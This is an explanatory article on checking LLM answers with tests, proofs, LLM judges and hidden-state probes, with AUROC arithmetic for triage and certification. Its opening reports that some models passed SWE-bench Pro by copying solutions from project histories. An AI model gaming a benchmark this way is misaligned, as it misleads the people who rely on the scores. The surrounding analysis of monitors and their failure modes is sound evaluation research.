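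A model can also pass a test by copying the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' histories. Copying makes the test a poor measure of ability, but it matters less to someone who only wants a working fix.

### What a proof guarantees

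A proof can cover every possible input, which a finite set of tests usually cannot. But a proof guarantees only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original question into that statement.

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, built a checker for an AI agent that answers questions about code, such as whether two programs do the same thing. A language model turns the agent's written explanation into formal claims, and a logic program tests whether the required property follows from them. A full guarantee would need two links:

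$$\text{what the code does} \Rightarrow \text{the agent's claims} \Rightarrow \text{the required property}$$

Sistla and colleagues check only the second link and leave the first to future work. In one small program from their paper, `d` is set to 2 and passed to a function that should only ever receive 0. If the agent correctly claims that `d` is not 0, the checker finds the violation. If the agent wrongly claimed that `d` is 0, the checker would miss the violation, even though its logic would be sound.

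Their agent made mistakes of this kind. It assumed from the names `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` that the two functions always give opposite results, and it kept reasoning wrongly about the two programs even when it had the functions' definitions.

The check still removed many errors. On 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent, it caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgements. On 20 known errors in which a program used a variable before giving it a value, it validated 13 of the agent's explanations, so a person would still have to examine the other seven. The user also had to supply the property to check, which is easy for a memory error and much harder for an open-ended question about what a program should do.

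A proof checker can also reject sound mathematics for technical reasons, as Lean apparently did in some of Noël's experiments.

### When a judge changes its mind

An LLM judge doesn't need runnable code or a formal statement, so it can assess an essay or a summary. But its verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters compare 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the preferred answer in 31.5% of pairs for the most consistent model and 50.4% for the least consistent. When the researchers repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, so the flips came from the order, not randomness.

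A common safeguard is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. On the pairs where a judge's preference flipped, which this safeguard discards, its first verdict matched the reference verdict 47 to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the pairs where its preference stayed the same, it matched 60 to 69% of the time, so at least three in ten of the remaining verdicts are still wrong.

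It also doubles the number of runs. Shaik and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict a flip from the judge's hidden state just before its first verdict. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across judges. For every judge, it beat a trained baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, logit margin and choice, and the lengths of the two answers, by 0.06 to 0.11. Without retraining, the probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

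This is a promising use of an internal score because the label requires only a second run of the judge. But a probe that predicts flips will miss wrong verdicts that are stable. It also needs the judge's hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models, and the researchers did not measure how much computing it would save.

Larger judges may flip less often, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current models. But large judges can still accept convincing errors. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, large reasoning models often gave full marks to flawed solutions that ended in the right answer. A large judge also doesn't always beat an internal score, as the mixed results of Gemini against Gnosis showed.

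### Probes on code

Code allows a direct comparison of tests and internal scores, since researchers can run tests on a program and use a probe to read the hidden states of the model that wrote it. The tests also label thousands of answers without human graders.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and recorded its hidden state at the end of each prompt, before it wrote any code. A linear probe on these states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first program would pass its tests. Predicting from prompt length alone gave 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted the part of each hidden state that length could predict.

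Length is only one sign of difficulty, though. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well those difficulty levels alone would predict success. The probe also can't check a program, because every attempt at the same prompt starts from the same hidden state, so a right and a wrong attempt get the same score.

Di Cicco also looked for a recognisable change in hidden states when a model repairs its code. The model failed 266 tasks at first and had up to four more attempts at each, with the error messages in the prompt. It fixed 14 programs on the first repair attempt and six on later ones. Twenty successes were too few to answer the question. The results do show that a test can reliably reject a program without giving the model enough information to fix it.

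To judge a program rather than a task, a probe has to separate right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many positions of a text over several rounds. On one such model, DiffuCoder, a probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for a score based on how evenly the model spread its output probabilities. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe reached 0.677 and the probability of the written program 0.703. The probes therefore had no consistent advantage over scores based on the output. The DiffuCoder result comes from only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe.

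The researchers also made small changes to working programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared passing and failing versions with the same kind of change. The DiffuCoder probe distinguished passing from failing versions with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. The probe therefore detected something besides programming style, but not well enough to replace a test that runs in a fraction of a second.

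Ribeiro and colleagues tried using such small faults as cleaner training data. They used a difference-of-means direction to pick the one correct program among four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. With directions fitted on examples from BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use software libraries, they picked the correct program 56.7% of the time on average, and 71 to 77% with the best settings. With directions fitted on programs with a single inserted fault, they separated new pairs of that kind 83.3% of the time, but picked the correct BigCodeBench program only 19.6% of the time.

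Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging independent attempts. Authorship may also play a part. Their ordinary training pairs combine a benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed program, so a direction trained on them could distinguish code by who wrote it. This would also help in the test if the correct candidate there was the reference solution. Pairs made by inserting faults into a program lack this clue. On HumanEval, a set of simpler tasks, the same change in training data lowered accuracy only from 52.8% to 47.6%, so authorship may not explain everything.

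A coding agent may spend dozens of steps reading files, editing code and running tests. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 such runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Linear probes predicted whether the current version of the code would pass the benchmark's tests, with AUROCs of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. When probes for passing tests were trained on one benchmark and applied to the other, their AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09, but a probe for whether the code parses dropped close to chance. Other probes predicted the outcomes of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

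Simpler cues might explain part of this. The benchmark's problems start with code that fails at least one test, so every hidden state recorded before the first edit is labeled "incorrect". A probe can therefore raise its score by detecting how far the run has got. The agent also runs tests and reads the results, so its hidden states may encode the results of these outside checks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but this control doesn't rule out either cue.

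### 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong

An AUROC of 0.81 or 0.95 sounds high, but its value depends on what someone does with the score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then fixes the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

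Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations from its average, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. An AUROC of 0.81 gives $d \approx 1.24$. To flag 95% of the wrong answers, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations above their average, on the side of the right answers. It then also flags a share of the right answers equal to

$$\Phi(1.645 - d) = \Phi(0.40) \approx 0.66$$

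With an AUROC of 0.95, $d$ is about 2.33 and the share falls to about 25%.

| | AUROC 0.81 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Right answers flagged | about 525 of 800 | about 198 of 800 |
| Answers that pass | 285 | 612 |
| Wrong answers among them | 10 (3.5%) | 10 (1.6%) |

Certification means accepting the answers that pass, without checking them again. If a user can tolerate only one wrong answer per 1,000 accepted, neither score is much help. About 160 of every 1,000 answers would pass with the better score, and practically none with the weaker one. Setting such a strict cut-off also requires knowing how the rare, highest scores among wrong answers are distributed, which would take thousands of labelled errors to measure.

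Both scores are useful for triage, which means deciding which answers to check first. If a reviewer has time for 200 of the 1,000 answers, a random selection will contain about 40 errors. The 200 answers scored as most likely to be wrong will contain about 105 errors at an AUROC of 0.81 and 154 at 0.95. The reviewer makes the final decision on each answer, so wrongly flagging a correct one wastes some time but does no lasting harm.

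Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and confident errors can make certification even harder. Suppose a score separates 180 of the wrong answers perfectly, but the other 20 have the same score distribution as the right answers. The AUROC is again 0.95, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. A cut-off that flags 190 errors must include half of those 20, so it also flags half of the right answers, which is 400 instead of 198.

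### Letting an outside check decide

A system can combine the two kinds of check by using internal scores to direct its effort and leaving acceptance to an outside check. For code, it might work as follows:

1. A score computed from the prompt shows which tasks the model will probably fail, and the system sends those to a stronger model.
2. While the model writes, the system abandons attempts whose scores fall too low.
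3. The system ranks the finished programs by score and runs the tests in that order.
4. It accepts the first program that passes.

Mistakes in an internal score do the least harm when the score only sets the order in which programs are tested. If one of four programs is correct, testing them in random order takes 2.5 runs on average to find it. If the score puts the correct program first three times in four, and in a random later place otherwise, the average is 1.5 runs. If the score is no better than chance on a new kind of task, the average goes back to 2.5, but the same program still passes the tests. Ribeiro and colleagues measured how often a score picks the right program, but not how much testing it saves in practice.

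Stopping attempts early can save more work, but it is riskier because a good attempt that the system abandons never reaches the outside check. Di Cicco's model made about 1,010 repair attempts to fix 20 programs, and about 980 of those attempts went to the 246 tasks it never solved. Using a score to identify those tasks in advance would have avoided nearly all the wasted work, though he did not test whether his probe could do this.

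An internal score can also help after a test has failed. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) proposes screening whole programs first and then ranking the lines of the suspicious ones. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on whole programs. With the best settings, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one in 81% of cases where the program was already known to be wrong. Finding faulty lines was much harder when the program might have been right, so the ranking suits a developer who has a failed test and needs to find the fault.

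To run even fewer outside checks, a system could let high-scoring answers skip them. The internal score alone would then decide whether to accept those answers, with the error rates in the table above. The system can limit the risk by sending a random sample of them to the outside check. In the example with an AUROC of 0.81, a sample of 100 passing answers should contain three or four errors. If it contained 15, the score would no longer be as reliable as it was when the cut-off was set.

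### When both checks miss the same errors

Requiring an answer to pass two checks helps most when the checks make different mistakes. Suppose a test suite accepts 20 of 200 wrong programs, and an internal score flags 95% of wrong programs. If the score flags the same share of those 20, it will catch 19 and only one will pass both checks. A score that accepted all 20 would add no protection beyond the tests.

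Training can produce this overlap. When the labels come from the same tests used for the final decision, the 20 programs are labeled "correct", and the probe learns to accept others like them. The problem won't show up in the probe's measured accuracy, because the evaluation uses those labels too. The agent probes of Silva and colleagues are at risk of this, because their labels come from the two benchmarks that OpenAI found to be flawed. If the tests are too strict, a probe can instead learn to reject working programs that don't use an expected name.

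A check can also rest on the same mistake as the answer. If a model misreads a task and writes its own tests, the tests may confirm the wrong behaviour. Similarly, a model that misreads a problem and writes both the formal statement and its proof may prove the wrong statement. An LLM judge that learned the same false fact as the model it is judging may approve the error. In that case, the model's hidden states may also look like those of a correct answer, as Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors.

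Repeated attempts make weak tests more dangerous. If each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others, then 50 wrong attempts at a task will produce at least one that passes with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A system that keeps generating programs until one passes the tests will therefore often accept a wrong program on tasks the model can't solve. An internal score reduces this risk if it stops hopeless attempts, but increases it if it gives high scores to wrong programs that also pass the tests, because the system then tests those programs first. To find out which is happening, a developer would have to use a third method to check programs that passed both, such as having an engineer read the code or writing new tests from the original specification.
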